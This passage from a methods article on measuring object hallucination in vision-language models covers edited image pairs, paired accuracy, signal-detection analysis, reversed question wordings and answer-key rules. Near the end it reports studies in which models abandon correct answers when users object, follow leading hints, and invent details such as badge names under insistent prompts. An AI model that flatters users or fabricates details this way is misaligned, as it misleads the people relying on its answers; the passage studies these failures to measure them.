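| GPT-4o (2024) | 81.6 | 64.4 | 66.4 | 39.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B (2023) | 68.9 | 39.6 | 44.6 | 14.8 |
| Coin flips | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |

The second column is lower than the third for 54 of the 55 models. A fixed preference for "yes" would lower both equally, so something else must cause the gap. The models repeat an answer more often when only the image changes than when only the question changes, which means the question influences the answer more than it should.

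### Edited pairs

Editing can remove an object from an image while leaving nearly everything else unchanged. *BEAF* (Moon, Nam and colleagues, 2024) took 500 COCO photographs, used POPE's lists of present and absent objects, and removed the present objects one category at a time, producing 1,727 edited copies. It asked the same questions about each original and its edited copies, so removing an apple should change the answer to "Is there an apple in this image?" from yes to no.

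To build POPEv2, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination*, covered one object in each of 500 COCO photographs with a black patch, without reconstructing the background. LLaVA-1.5 7B answered that the object was present in 95.4% of the originals and 51.0% of the patched copies. The figures were 88.4% and 5.8% for the smallest Qwen2-VL model (2 billion parameters), and 94.6% and 35.8% for the largest (72 billion).

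A false alarm on a patched image is hard to interpret. In one example, a woman and a girl are looking at a black patch where a laptop used to be. A person might reasonably suspect that the laptop is still behind it. The patch could also have the opposite effect if a model treats it as a sign that something is gone. An evaluator could check for this by putting a patch of the same size elsewhere in the original photograph and asking about the visible laptop.

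HallusionBench, which has 455 control pairs, includes images edited to contradict general knowledge. One chart shows India with the world's second-largest population, while the matching chart shows the United Kingdom with the largest, followed by China and the USA. A model that answers from memory will answer that India is second for both charts. In tests by Chan and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5 7B again answered yes about nine times in ten, and got only 45.6% of the answers right.

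A more recent set, CWBench, covers edits to colors, shapes and counts as well as to the presence of objects. Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer*, had one model plan each edit, an image editor carry it out, and another model check it. Each question has four options, so random guessing gets both images right 6.25% of the time. The table shows results in percent. The last column is the product of the first two, the score expected if a model's errors on the two images were unrelated.

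| Model | Original right | Edited right | Both right | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 50.0 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4 | 79.6 | 43.4 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 72.1 | 79.3 | 57.6 | 57.1 |

The models' low scores for answering correctly on both images are almost exactly what would be expected from their ordinary error rates, so they are not evidence of a special difficulty with changes. Sun and colleagues instead conclude from these scores that the models stop answering correctly when the evidence changes.

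The first two columns also show that DeepSeek-V4.1 scored 25 percentage points higher on the edited images than on the originals. The planning model had instructions to avoid tiny details, which probably made the edited evidence easier to see. Two images of the same scene can differ in difficulty, so the evaluator should report their scores separately.

### How edits go wrong

An editing program usually works from a mask, which marks the pixels to replace. Winter, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectDrop*, explain why the mask's size is hard to choose. If the mask fits tightly around the object, the object's shadow and reflection stay in the picture, and the program often fills the gap with a similar object because that best fits the leftover shadow. If the mask is large enough to cover the shadow and reflection, the program also erases parts of the scene that should have stayed.

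A leftover trace is different from a scene that merely suggests the object. A dining table with plates and glasses but no forks makes a hard but fair absent probe, because the forks are missing. A cat's tail sticking out from behind a sofa, the kind of fragment Moon and colleagues warn about, makes the answer key wrong because part of the cat is still there.

Evaluators can use suggestive scenes deliberately. *AutoHallusion* (Wu, Guan et al., 2024) removes the object that the rest of the scene most strongly implies, such as the keyboard in front of a monitor. It also inserts objects that don't belong, such as a cooking pot in an office. Insertion provides a case that POPE lacks, in which an object is present in an unlikely place.

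A model can also answer correctly by detecting edits if every absent image is an edited copy and every present image is an untouched original. BEAF partly avoids this by also asking about objects that are still in the edited copies, so 6,267 of its 20,465 questions about edited images have the answer yes. A clearly lower hit rate on those 6,267 questions than on the originals would suggest that the editing itself makes the model answer no.

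### Screening the edits

Moon and colleagues first used an automatic editor. People then sorted the results into usable and unusable, and annotators corrected the remaining shadows, afterimages and fragments by hand.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used human ratings to choose a program for removing pedestrians, vehicles and other objects from driving scenes. Five people rated samples from three programs on a five-point scale. They first rated the realism of the edited picture alone. Then they saw it next to the original and rated how well the program had removed the object, whether it had removed shadows, reflections and similar effects, and whether the rest of the scene was intact. One program averaged 4.61 and the others 3.40 and 3.65. The gap was largest on shadows and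 reflections, which the top-rated program is designed to remove.

Manalu and colleagues still inspected the final edits and excluded a case if the object remained visible, if something else in the picture identified it, or if the editing left an obvious flaw. In one example, the edit removed a car but left the red glare of its tail lights.

Side-by-side ratings are good for finding damage, but the raters know what used to be in the picture. The answer key should depend more on what people see when they have never seen the original. So it is worth showing the edited image alone to new people, asking them the probe question, and letting them answer "can't tell".

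Automatic checks are cheaper but weaker. Moon and colleagues measured how well CLIP matched the object's name to the part of the picture where the object was. The score fell from 53.7 to 47.9 after the object was removed. Without a score for places that never contained the object, it is hard to tell whether this drop is large. Sun and colleagues kept 2,959 of 5,079 candidate pairs after two rounds of filtering. A model that checks edits may make the same mistakes as the models under test. If it wrongly detects a removed object, it will reject the pair, and the set will lose some of its hardest absent probes.

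The alternative is to remove the object from the real scene. Winter and colleagues had photographers take a picture from a tripod, remove one object, and photograph the scene again without changing the lighting or anything else. They collected 2,500 such pairs to train an image editor, but the same procedure would work for a test set. It is limited by cost, and it only works for objects small enough for people to move.

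For video, the evaluator can make similar pairs from fixed-camera footage by taking one clip from before an object enters the view and another from after. Sound is even easier, because adding a recorded bark to a street recording leaves the rest unchanged. The evaluator should then add a different sound to the version without the bark, so that a model can't answer correctly just by detecting that something was added.

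### What the two answers mean together

With one question and two images there are four possible results. BEAF gives each a name.

| With the entity | Without it | Name in BEAF | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | True Understanding | the model perceived the entity, guessed luckily, or noticed the editing |
| yes | yes | Stubbornness (positive) | a low presence threshold, a preference for "yes", agreement with the question, or expectation from context |
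| no | no | Stubbornness (negative) | the model overlooked the entity or needs strong evidence to report it |
| no | yes | Ignorance | an unlucky guess, confusion between the images, or a mistake in the answer key |

These names suggest causes that the answers can't establish. "Stubbornness" implies that a model refuses to change its answer, but a model that cannot make out a small remote control on a sofa will also give the same answer to both questions.

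These are the shares of pairs with each result for four models with about 7 billion parameters, in percent.

| Model | Both right | Yes twice | No twice | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra | 52.7 | 31.2 | 15.7 | 0.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 33.5 | 51.3 | 14.6 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 32.6 | 61.3 | 6.0 | 0.1 |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 24.6 | 72.1 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The models almost never gave reversed answers. When they changed their answer at all, they nearly always changed it in the right direction.

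BEAF's remaining measure, Indecision, covers questions about objects that the edit did not touch. It is the share of these questions that a model gets right for one version of the image and wrong for the other, and it was between 5.2% and 7.0% for these four models. Moon and colleagues interpret it as a sign that a model answers without relying on the image. It could also arise because the edit damaged the background or changed the context that the model uses to answer. In one scene, Shikra wrongly reported several objects, but most of its answers were right after the researchers removed a vase or a book.

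Paired accuracy is the share of pairs with both answers right. A model that ignores the images and says yes with probability y gets both right with probability y(1 − y). As with the ProbMed pairs, this is 25% for a coin flip and zero for a model that always says yes. The usual 25% is therefore the highest expected score for blind guessing. A model that guesses yes 85% of the time would get about 13%. For NaturalBench's groups of four, the probability of getting all four right is y²(1 − y)², which is 6.25% for a coin flip and again zero for a model that always says yes.

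Paired accuracy also has a simple relation to the hit rate and false-alarm rate. The hits come from pairs with both answers right and pairs with yes twice. The false alarms come from pairs with yes twice and reversed pairs. Subtracting one from the other cancels the pairs with yes twice, so

paired accuracy = H − F + share of reversed pairs.

When reversed pairs are rare, as in BEAF, paired accuracy nearly equals H − F. For LLaVA-1.5, H is 93.9% and F is 61.4%, a difference of 32.5 points, and paired accuracy is 32.6%.

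### A worked case: LLaVA-1.5 on NaturalBench

Chan and colleagues tested changes to a model's attention on several of these benchmarks and also published scores for the unchanged models. On NaturalBench's yes-or-no questions, LLaVA-1.5 7B had a simple accuracy of 60.22%, a paired accuracy of 21.55% and a yes-rate of 85.67%. These three numbers are enough to work out all four results if every reply was yes or no.

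1. **Same answer twice.** Such a pair always has one right answer and one wrong, so it adds half a pair to simple accuracy. The share is 2 × (60.22 − 21.55) = 77.34%.
2. **Reversed.** This is what remains: 100 − 21.55 − 77.34 = 1.11%.
3. **Yes twice.** Pairs with two different answers contain one yes each, so they add half their share to the yes-rate. The share with yes twice is 85.67 − (21.55 + 1.11)/2 = 74.34%.
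4. **No twice.** This leaves 77.34 − 74.34 = 3.00%.

The 5,800 questions make 2,900 pairs. The model got both answers right in about 625 pairs, answered yes twice in 2,156, answered no twice in 87, and got both wrong in 32.

LLaVA-1.5's paired accuracy of 21.55% is below the 25% expected from random guessing, but, as with GPT-4o on ProbMed, this does not mean that the model perceives nothing. Random guessing would also reverse the two correct answers in 25% of pairs, while LLaVA-1.5 reversed them in about 1%. In the 657 pairs where it gave two different answers, both were correct 95% of the time.

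The hit rate is 21.55 + 74.34 = 95.89% and the false-alarm rate is 74.34 + 1.11 = 75.45%. These give d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 1.74 − 0.69 ≈ 1.05, compared with zero for random guessing. So LLaVA-1.5 can tell the two images apart moderately well, but it scores below random guessing because it answers yes so often.

The same calculation for two related models shows how much this readiness matters.

| Model | Yes-rate (%) | Hit rate (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | Paired accuracy (%) | d′ |
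|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 85.7 | 95.9 | 75.5 | 21.6 | 1.05 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 77.2 | 92.3 | 62.0 | 31.8 | 1.12 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 61.3 | 80.7 | 41.8 | 40.9 | 1.07 |

Paired accuracy nearly doubles from the first row to the last, while d′ hardly changes. Measured by d′, the 13B model perceives about as much as the others, but it says yes less often. Someone who saw only the paired scores would probably conclude that it perceives much more. Paired accuracy is useful for exposing a strong tendency to say yes because it penalizes one, but it does not separate that tendency from perception.

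Paired accuracy can rank models in the wrong order. On BEAF, InstructBLIP has a slightly higher paired accuracy than LLaVA-1.5 (33.5% against 32.6%) but a lower d′ (0.98 against 1.26).

NaturalBench includes a test that removes much of the effect of this tendency. For each image, the researchers compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, then set a threshold for each question so that the two images had to get different answers. The share of questions with both images right rose from 38.6% to 86.2% for LLaVA-1.5 13B and from 65.0% to 94.0% for GPT-4o, including multiple-choice questions. Part of the rise comes from easier guessing, because random guesses get both images right half the time when the answers must differ, compared with a quarter of the time otherwise. Even so, the models had far more information about the images than their separate answers showed.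 In ordinary use, a model sees only one image and can't make this comparison.

Readers also need to check which pairs a published paired score covers. For LLaVA-1.5 7B on BEAF, Chan and colleagues report a paired accuracy of 78.6%, while Moon and colleagues report 32.6%. The higher figure probably includes questions about objects that nobody removed, for which giving the same answer twice is correct. On MME, Chan and colleagues report a simple accuracy of 79.0% and a paired accuracy of 30.8%. These scores can't describe the same pairs, because if 21% of answers are wrong, at most 42% of pairs contain an error and at least 58% are fully right. All of their MME paired scores are whole multiples of 1/130, so they seem to come from 130 pairs, although the benchmark's 2,374 questions would make 1,187. If papers published the number of pairs with each of the four results, readers could catch such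 differences and calculate H and F themselves.

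## Wording the questions so that yes does not always mean present

On NaturalBench, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered "yes" to both photographs in about three quarters of the pairs. The cause may be a low threshold for judging something present, or a lean towards "yes" as a reply (yes-saying), whether from acquiescence or from a preference for the word. Matching the photographs more closely would not reveal the cause, because the question and the meaning of "yes" would stay the same.

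The two explanations predict different answers when "yes" means "absent". Suppose a photograph contains a brown smudge that might be a bench, and the question is "Is the image free of benches?" A model with a low threshold takes the smudge for a bench and answers "no". A yes-saying model answers "yes", meaning that there is no bench. Both models would answer "yes" to "Is there a bench in the image?"

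Reverse-keyed survey items work the same way, and *VALSE* (2021), a benchmark of image captions, applied a similar idea to pictures. In half of its existence items, the true caption is like "There are animals shown" and the false one is like "There are no animals shown". In the other half, the negative caption is true. A model that only favors affirmative sentences gets half of these items right.

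### Asking each question both ways

The evaluator asks about every image in both wordings, each time in a fresh conversation. That gives four kinds of question.

| | Bench in the image | No bench in the image |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: "Is there a bench in the image?" | "yes" is a hit | "yes" is a false alarm |
| Reversed: "Is the image free of benches?" | "no" is a hit | "no" is a false alarm |

The evaluator first recodes each reply as a report of presence or absence, so the hit rate for the reversed wording is the share of present probes that the model answers with "no". If a model answers from what it perceives and has no bias towards either reply, H and F should be about the same in both rows.

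Each wording gives its own criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is negative when the model reports presence readily. Write t for the presence threshold and y for the strength of yes-saying. In the direct wording, yes-saying makes it easier to report presence, so it lowers the criterion. In the reversed wording it makes it easier to report absence, so it raises the criterion:

c(direct) = t − y

c(reversed) = t + y

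Adding the two lines cancels y, so the threshold t is the mean of the two criteria. Subtracting the direct criterion from the reversed one cancels t, so yes-saying, y, is half that difference.

A hypothetical model might have H = 0.95 and F = 0.30 with the direct wording, and H = 0.80 and F = 0.10 with the reversed wording.

1. The direct criterion is −½(1.645 − 0.524) = −0.56.
2. The reversed criterion is −½(0.842 − 1.282) = +0.22.
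3. The threshold is (−0.56 + 0.22)/2 = −0.17.
4. Yes-saying is (0.22 + 0.56)/2 = 0.39.

Most of this model's bias toward reporting benches therefore comes from yes-saying. With the same discrimination and no yes-saying, its hit rate would be about 89% instead of 95%, and its false-alarm rate would be about 18% instead of 30%.

The direct wording alone could never have revealed this. These three models have identical scores on it.

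| Model | Direct H and F | Reversed H and F | Threshold | Yes-saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold only | 95%, 30% | 95%, 30% | −0.56 | 0 |
| Mixture (the example above) | 95%, 30% | 80%, 10% | −0.17 | 0.39 |
| Yes-saying only | 95%, 30% | 70%, 5% | 0 | 0.56 |

The derivation assumes that the threshold and the strength of the lean towards "yes" are the same in both wordings. Either assumption could be wrong, which is a good reason to use several reversed wordings.

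### What happened when a study tried it

FLIPACT, the test in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, applies this method to text models. Each of its 1,880 questions describes a situation, such as a very dry room, and asks whether using a tool, such as a humidifier, is a wise choice. For 16 models, the researchers also asked three reversed versions: whether using the tool would be unwise, whether the person should avoid it, and whether it is a mistake.

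When asked whether the tool was a wise choice, all 16 models answered "yes" less often than the answer key warranted, so they looked cautious. The reversed wordings revealed differences among them, as these four models illustrate. The last three columns are measured in steps on the study's own evidence scale, where positive criteria and thresholds mean caution about acting. The last column is yes-saying with its sign changed.

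| Model | Yes-rate, direct wording | Criterion, direct wording | Threshold | Lean towards "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | +2.50 | +2.80 | −0.30 |
| phi-4 | 36% | +1.45 | +2.19 | −0.74 |
| GLM-4-32B | 20% | +2.56 | −0.86 | +3.42 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18% | +3.07 | −0.17 | +3.24 |

Gemma-2-27B and GLM-4-32B have nearly the same criterion in the direct wording, but for different reasons. Gemma mostly answered "no" when asked whether using the tool was wise and "yes" when asked whether it was unwise, so it really was reluctant to recommend action. GLM mostly answered "no" to both questions, as did three Qwen3.5 models. The other twelve models stayed cautious after the researchers removed the lean toward one answer.

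The researchers also tried the method on a model that returns a probability instead of text, so it cannot lean toward an answer word. Its estimated lean was −0.20, with an uncertainty of 0.24, which is consistent with zero. This is reassuring because a faulty method could have shown a clear lean.

The choice of reversed wording mattered for some models. Llama-3.3-70B looked cautious when asked whether the tool was unwise or a mistake, but not when asked whether the person should avoid it, so using only the "avoid" wording would have given a misleading result for this model.

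The arithmetic also applies to existence questions, but FLIPACT has no images, so its numbers don't establish how often vision-language models lean towards "no".

### When the model misreads the reversed question

The most serious objection to reversed questions is that they need some form of negation, which vision-language models handle badly. A model that overlooks the "not" will give the wrong answer no matter how well it perceives the image.

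*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to negate 7,379 ordinary questions about images, producing questions such as "Who did not write this book?" Each has two lettered answers, so a bias towards "yes" cannot affect the results. Accuracy fell by an average of 29.7 points across 20 models, and several scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

A model that scores that low has to be perceiving something, because it is wrong so consistently. Suppose a model has accuracy p on the original questions and overlooks the negation in a share s of the negated ones. Its accuracy on the negated questions is then (1 − s)p + s(1 − p), and solving for s gives a rough estimate of that share.

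| Model | Original questions (%) | Negated questions (%) | Estimated share misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-1B | 80.7 | 32.2 | 79% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3 | 47.9 | 55% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.8 | 57.2 | 41% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.2 | 72.7 | 23% |

These shares are probably a little high, since GPT-4o made some mistakes in rewriting the questions (3 in a checked sample of 100), and negation may make a question harder in other ways. The formula also explains why larger models in some families did worse than smaller ones before the largest did better, a pattern Zhang and colleagues noticed. If a model keeps missing the "not", it answers wrongly more often as its perception improves.

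Newer models still have the problem. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, found that three models with about 8 billion parameters scored between 65.1% and 73.2% on the same benchmark. Avoiding the word "not" doesn't help much. The same three models scored between 50.5% and 63.8% on 1,000 questions that express negation without "not", "no" or "without". A language model generated those questions, so some of the errors may be in the questions themselves.

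Image-matching models such as CLIP can be worse at handling negation. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025) reports that CLIP chose the right caption 82% of the time when it was affirmative and 3% when it was negated.

Some evidence suggests that models can process negation and still answer as if they hadn't. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found components in text models that handle negation correctly, and attention in later layers that promotes a shortcut to the wrong answer. Switching off that attention greatly improved accuracy. Instructions can also help. When Cai and colleagues added a one-sentence strategy for the type of question, InternVL3-8B's score rose from 65.1% to 79.1% with no change to the images. But a fixed rule of answering the positive question and then picking the other option lowered the 2-billion-parameter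 Qwen3-VL's score from 51.0% to 29.8%.

### Using d′ to catch misreading

The method depends on telling misreading apart from yes-saying, which is possible because misreading also reduces discrimination. Yes-saying shifts the criterion but leaves d′ unchanged, whereas a misread question turns a correct perception into a wrong report.

The earlier model has only a low threshold, so its true yes-saying is zero. In the direct wording, it has H = 95%, F = 30% and d′ = 2.17. This is what happens when it misreads some of the reversed questions.

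| Share misread | Reversed H | Reversed F | Reversed d′ | Apparent threshold | Apparent yes-saying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 30% | 2.17 | −0.56 | 0 |
| 20% | 77% | 38% | 1.04 | −0.39 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
| 100% | 5% | 70% | −2.17 | 0 | 0.56 |

Even 20% misreading leads to a false estimate of yes-saying, but it also halves d′, which can alert the evaluator. At 100% misreading, the criteria match those of a model with only yes-saying, and only the changed sign of d′ distinguishes the two. In the earlier invented example, d′ was nearly the same in the direct wording (2.17) and the reversed wording (2.12), so the estimate of yes-saying is believable.

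Comparing each pair of answers also helps distinguish yes-saying from overlooked negation. For an image without a bench, a yes-saying model tends to answer "yes" to both the positive and negated wordings. A model that overlooks the negation but correctly detects no bench answers "no" to both. For an image with a bench, both models answer "yes" twice, so only the absent probes separate them.

If d′ falls clearly under reversal, the evaluator should not report the two components as meaningful. The evaluator can first check whether the model has trouble with the language by replacing the image with a sentence like "The photograph shows an oven and a sink and nothing else", then asking whether the photograph is free of refrigerators. Because this test involves no image, a model that answers incorrectly has not understood the question.

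Some reversed wordings are also ambiguous to people. Someone who answers "yes" to "Isn't there a bench?" may mean that the bench is there. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), a text-only study, avoids this by asking "Is it true that..." and "Is it false that...", which keeps the two questions as alike as possible. "Is the bench missing?" suggests that there ought to be a bench. It is safer to define the replies in the question: "Answer yes if the image contains no bench, and no if it contains one."

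### Agreement, or just the word?

Direct and reversed questions measure how much a model favors "yes", but they can't separate acquiescence from a preference for the word, because answering "yes" to either wording also means agreeing with it. Likewise, the four FLIPACT models that kept answering "no" might prefer that word or might tend to reject whatever the question proposes.

Asking whether the model disagrees makes the two pull in different directions.

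| Question | "Yes" reports | Agreeing with the statement favors | Preferring "yes" favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you agree that the image contains a bench? | presence | presence | presence |
| Do you agree that the image contains no bench? | absence | absence | absence |
| Do you disagree that the image contains a bench? | absence | presence | absence |
| Do you disagree that the image contains no bench? | presence | absence | presence |

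The arithmetic is the same as before, with four criteria instead of two. Acquiescence is half the difference between the average criterion for the two "no bench" statements and the average for the two "bench" statements. Word preference is half the difference between the average for the two questions where "yes" reports absence and the average for the two where it reports presence. The threshold is the mean of all four criteria.

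The last question is a double negative, which is likely to cause errors given the results above. A model might also agree with the question as a whole ("yes, I disagree") instead of the statement inside it, which would look like a preference for "yes". Using letters as answers avoids both problems. The evaluator shows the statement and asks for A if it is true and B if it is false, then swaps the letters for half the questions. Agreement shows up as a lean towards "true" under either lettering, and a preference for one letter cancels out.

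Braun tested five text models with some of these forms, on nine tasks using legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral form offered two options ("What kind of clause is this?", to be answered "Valid" or "Void"). Other forms asked whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, and whether it disagreed. These are the English counts, out of 3,394 questions per form. Option A is the one named first in the neutral form.

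| Model | Chose A in the neutral form | "Yes" to "Do you agree that A?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree that A?" | "Yes" across the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,915 | 2,279 | 2,004 | 63% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2,704 | 1,416 | 2,660 | 60% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2,985 | 2,557 | 1,789 | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1,768 | 1,289 | 3,125 | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 2,129 | 1,417 | 1,918 | 49% |

The counts don't support Braun's conclusion that in English the models lean towards "no" regardless of what "no" means in the question. A model that answered from content alone would say "yes" to one of the two questions about each text, or 50% of the time. Four of the five models said "yes" more often than that, and GPT-4o said it about half the time.

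The discrepancy comes from the baseline. In the "disagree" form, "no" means option A, but the published percentages compare the number of "no" replies with the number of times the model chose B in the neutral form. Llama-3.1-8B replied "no" 1,390 times and chose B 479 times, which is reported as an increase of 190%. It chose A 2,915 times in the neutral form, so the 1,390 "no" replies are a decrease of 52% when compared with A.

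Braun's other conclusion, that the models don't acquiesce as people do, has better support. Every model chose option A less often when asked to agree with it than when offered both options. But the neutral question always named A first, so a preference for the first option would have raised that count. The study also didn't ask the models to agree with option B, which the four-question design needs to separate acquiescence from the threshold. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

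The evidence on which of the two matters more in vision-language models is indirect. Pham and Schott found that models leaned towards "yes" on questions about objects but mostly towards "no" on questions about attributes, which a fixed preference for one word can't explain. Chan and colleagues found that their changes to a model's attention affected yes/no replies much more than other kinds of output, so part of the lean may come from the yes/no format.

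### Leaving out the word yes

An evaluator who only wants to measure the presence threshold can avoid yes-saying by asking "Is a bench present or absent?" or by offering two statements, one for each possibility. Both formats make the model choose between options instead of agreeing with a single claim. The model may still favor the word "present", or whichever option comes first, so the evaluator should vary the order.

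*MissingBench-Verified* (2026) pairs 452 images from which an essential part of something has been edited out with the originals, and asks whether the part is clearly visible, hard to see or not visible. Nine deployed models were right about 94.2% to 99.8% of the originals, but answered "not visible" for only 39.6% to 70.1% of the edited images, compared with 97.6% for human annotators.

GPT-6 Luna called the removed part clearly visible in 39.2% of the edited images and hard to see in another 18.1%. So false reports of presence can be common even when the model isn't asked for a "yes". A likely cause is expectation from context, since the objects would normally have the missing parts. The labels may also contribute, because two of the three indicate presence, so a model picking at random would be wrong about two thirds of the edited images.

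Changing the answer format can affect measured discrimination as well as the lean. In FLIPACT, models kept much the same ranking by discrimination when lettered options listed "Yes" first (a rank correlation of at least 0.87 with the ordinary wording), but the correlation was only 0.58 when "No" came first. The check on d′ is therefore as necessary for neutral choices as for reversed questions.

### POPE's four templates

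Li and colleagues based their claim that POPE is stable on four question wordings, which gave LLaVA an average F1 of 67.43 with a standard deviation of 0.78. But LLaVA said "yes" to nearly everything, and F1 barely changes when a model does that. On a balanced set, F1 = 2H/(1 + H + F), where H is the share of present objects that get a "yes" and F is the share of absent objects that do. If H is 100%, a fall in F from 100% to 90% raises F1 only from 66.7% to 69.0%.

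Inverting the formula gives the number of absent objects that LLaVA correctly rejected under each template. The first row follows from the published results, and the other rows assume that LLaVA still said "yes" to every present object.

| Template | F1 | Correct rejections, of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a bench in the image? | 68.65 | 136 |
| Can you see a bench in the image? | 67.58 | about 60 |
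| Does the image contain a bench? | 66.83 | about 10 |
| Have you noticed a bench in the image? | 66.67 | about 0 |

LLaVA rejected more than ten times as many absent objects under the first template as under the third, where it rejected almost none, even though the templates had similar F1 scores. Wording also affected PaliGemma in the DASH study, where one familiar wording cut its false alarms by more than half.

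A more balanced model would have made this a better test of stability, but it still would not have tested for yes-saying, because "yes" means "present" in all four templates. FLIPACT shows how little such rewording can reveal. At least 15 of its 16 models still looked cautious under each of five rephrasings in which "yes" still meant that the person should act. So each rephrasing missed the problem in at least three of the four models whose caution disappeared when the researchers reversed the question.

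### Leading and insistent questions

Users often hint at the answer they expect, and a benchmark of neutral questions leaves these hints out. Evaluators who want to include them should test them as a separate condition, because leading phrases shift the answers for reasons unrelated to the image.

Small changes in wording can make models say "yes" more often. In Braun's English data, adding "Do you agree that" to the plain yes/no question raised the number of "yes" replies for all five models, and changing it to "Don't you agree that" raised it again. Together, the two changes added 5 to 16 percentage points. Even models that don't acquiesce in general may be swayed by a leading question.

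A question can also take the object for granted. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, asked in two ways about objects that were plausible in an image but absent from it. For a photograph of a baseball game, the neutral question was "Does the image contain a baseball cap?" and the loaded one was "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" Qwen2-VL-7B denied the object in 86.8% of cases when the question was neutral, but rejected the assumption in 59.3% when the question was loaded. Molmo-7B-D's rate fell from 61.2% to 29.1%.

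Khayatan and colleagues attribute such errors to reliance on the text over the image. The comparison partly supports this, since the images and objects are the same, but the format also changed from a yes/no answer to an open one in which the model has to volunteer a correction. None of the loaded questions were about objects that were present, so a model that objected to every question would have scored 100%. The evaluator should therefore also ask, for example, about the logo on a cap that is in the image.

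Measuring how far a model follows hints requires hints toward both the right and the wrong answer. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used 100 questions about which of two objects is closer to the camera. One version of each question added "According to me, the answer is (A)" and another named (B), so the hint was right once and wrong once. The gap in accuracy between the two versions measures the hint's influence.

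The evaluator can do the same for existence questions by adding "I think there is a bench" or "I don't think there is a bench" to both present and absent probes, then calculating a criterion for each hint. Half the difference between the two criteria is the effect of the suggestion. Siding with the user in this way is called sycophancy, and it can also appear after the first answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) cites earlier work in which vision-language models gave up correct answers when the user objected. The evaluator needs to object to both correct and incorrect answers, since a model should change an incorrect one.

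Insistence is harder to study because people who insist usually change the request too. *Tone Matters* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 600 images in which some detail, such as the name on a badge, was missing or illegible. The five prompts ranged from a calm question to an order to provide the name "without refusal, explanation, or deviation". The models invented details much more often under the second prompt than under the first. The rate did not rise steadily after that, and for each model it fell at some stronger level.

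A change of task alone could explain the first jump, which Hong and colleagues attribute to mild pressure. The first prompt asked whether the name was clearly visible, yes or no, while the second asked the model to try to transcribe it. A cleaner test would ask "Is the name legible?" throughout, make only the tone more insistent, and include badges that anyone could read.

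## Writing the answer key and coding the replies

Hit rates and false-alarm rates depend on which answer the evaluator marks as right for each question and which replies the evaluator counts as "yes" or "no". Errors in either decision can make a model seem to have weak perception or a readiness to say yes when it has neither.

### Rules to settle before running any model

The question "Is there a bear in the image?" has no obvious answer when the image shows a teddy bear. Neuhaus and Hein found that COCO's annotators handled such cases inconsistently, and POPE inherited the inconsistency. An answer key needs a written rule for each kind of borderline case, and the rules below are one workable set.

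| Issue | Example | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest visible part | a thin stripe of carrot in coleslaw | present if people who see only this image can identify it |
| Toys | a teddy bear | not a bear, but a valid present probe for "toy bear" |
| Pictures | a dog on a poster | not a dog |
| Reflections | a person in a mirror | a person |
| Category borders | a motor scooter, for "motorcycle" | leave the question out, or define the term in it |
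| Synonyms and broader terms | "couch" or "furniture", where the label is "sofa" | present, so never an absent probe |
| No label | an object that nobody marked | unknown until someone has looked for it |

Other rules could work equally well. Many people would say there is a dog on the poster, for instance. If a rule departs from everyday usage, the evaluator has to state it in the question ("Is there a real dog in the image, not just a picture of one?"). Otherwise the key will mark a model wrong for using a word differently from the evaluator.

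The evaluator should settle the answer key and coding rules before seeing any replies. If the evaluator later rechecks only the answers marked wrong, every correction raises the model's score, while answers that happened to match wrong labels still count as correct. A fair recheck covers every question, or a random sample, and hides the replies from the people doing it.

The people who write the key can acquiesce too. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had at least 11 people classify each object in several image collections, showing them a proposed class and allowing "can't solve" as an answer. On a smaller set, the researchers compared these answers with answers given without a proposal. The proposal raised the proposed class's share of votes by about 17 percentage points for COCO's kitchen objects and 4.5 points for its animals. An evaluator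 who asks people to confirm a list of objects will therefore get a key that leans towards "present". Asking "Is a bowl present or absent, or can't you tell?" is more neutral.

### Does unlabeled mean absent?

POPE counts a category as absent if COCO's annotators did not mark it. Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated 5,000 COCO images and found 51,487 objects, 40% more than the 36,781 in the original labels.

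This does not make 40% of absent probes wrong. Many of the additional objects were small or partly hidden, or belonged to crowds that COCO had marked only as a group. A tenth person in a crowd of nine doesn't change the answer to "Is there a person in the image?" The count also depends on how strict the criteria are. The researchers counted 16,219 missing objects when they included all sizes and required a class probability of at least 50%, based on the annotators' votes. They counted 2,685 when they required a height of at least 40 pixels and a probability of at least 80%.

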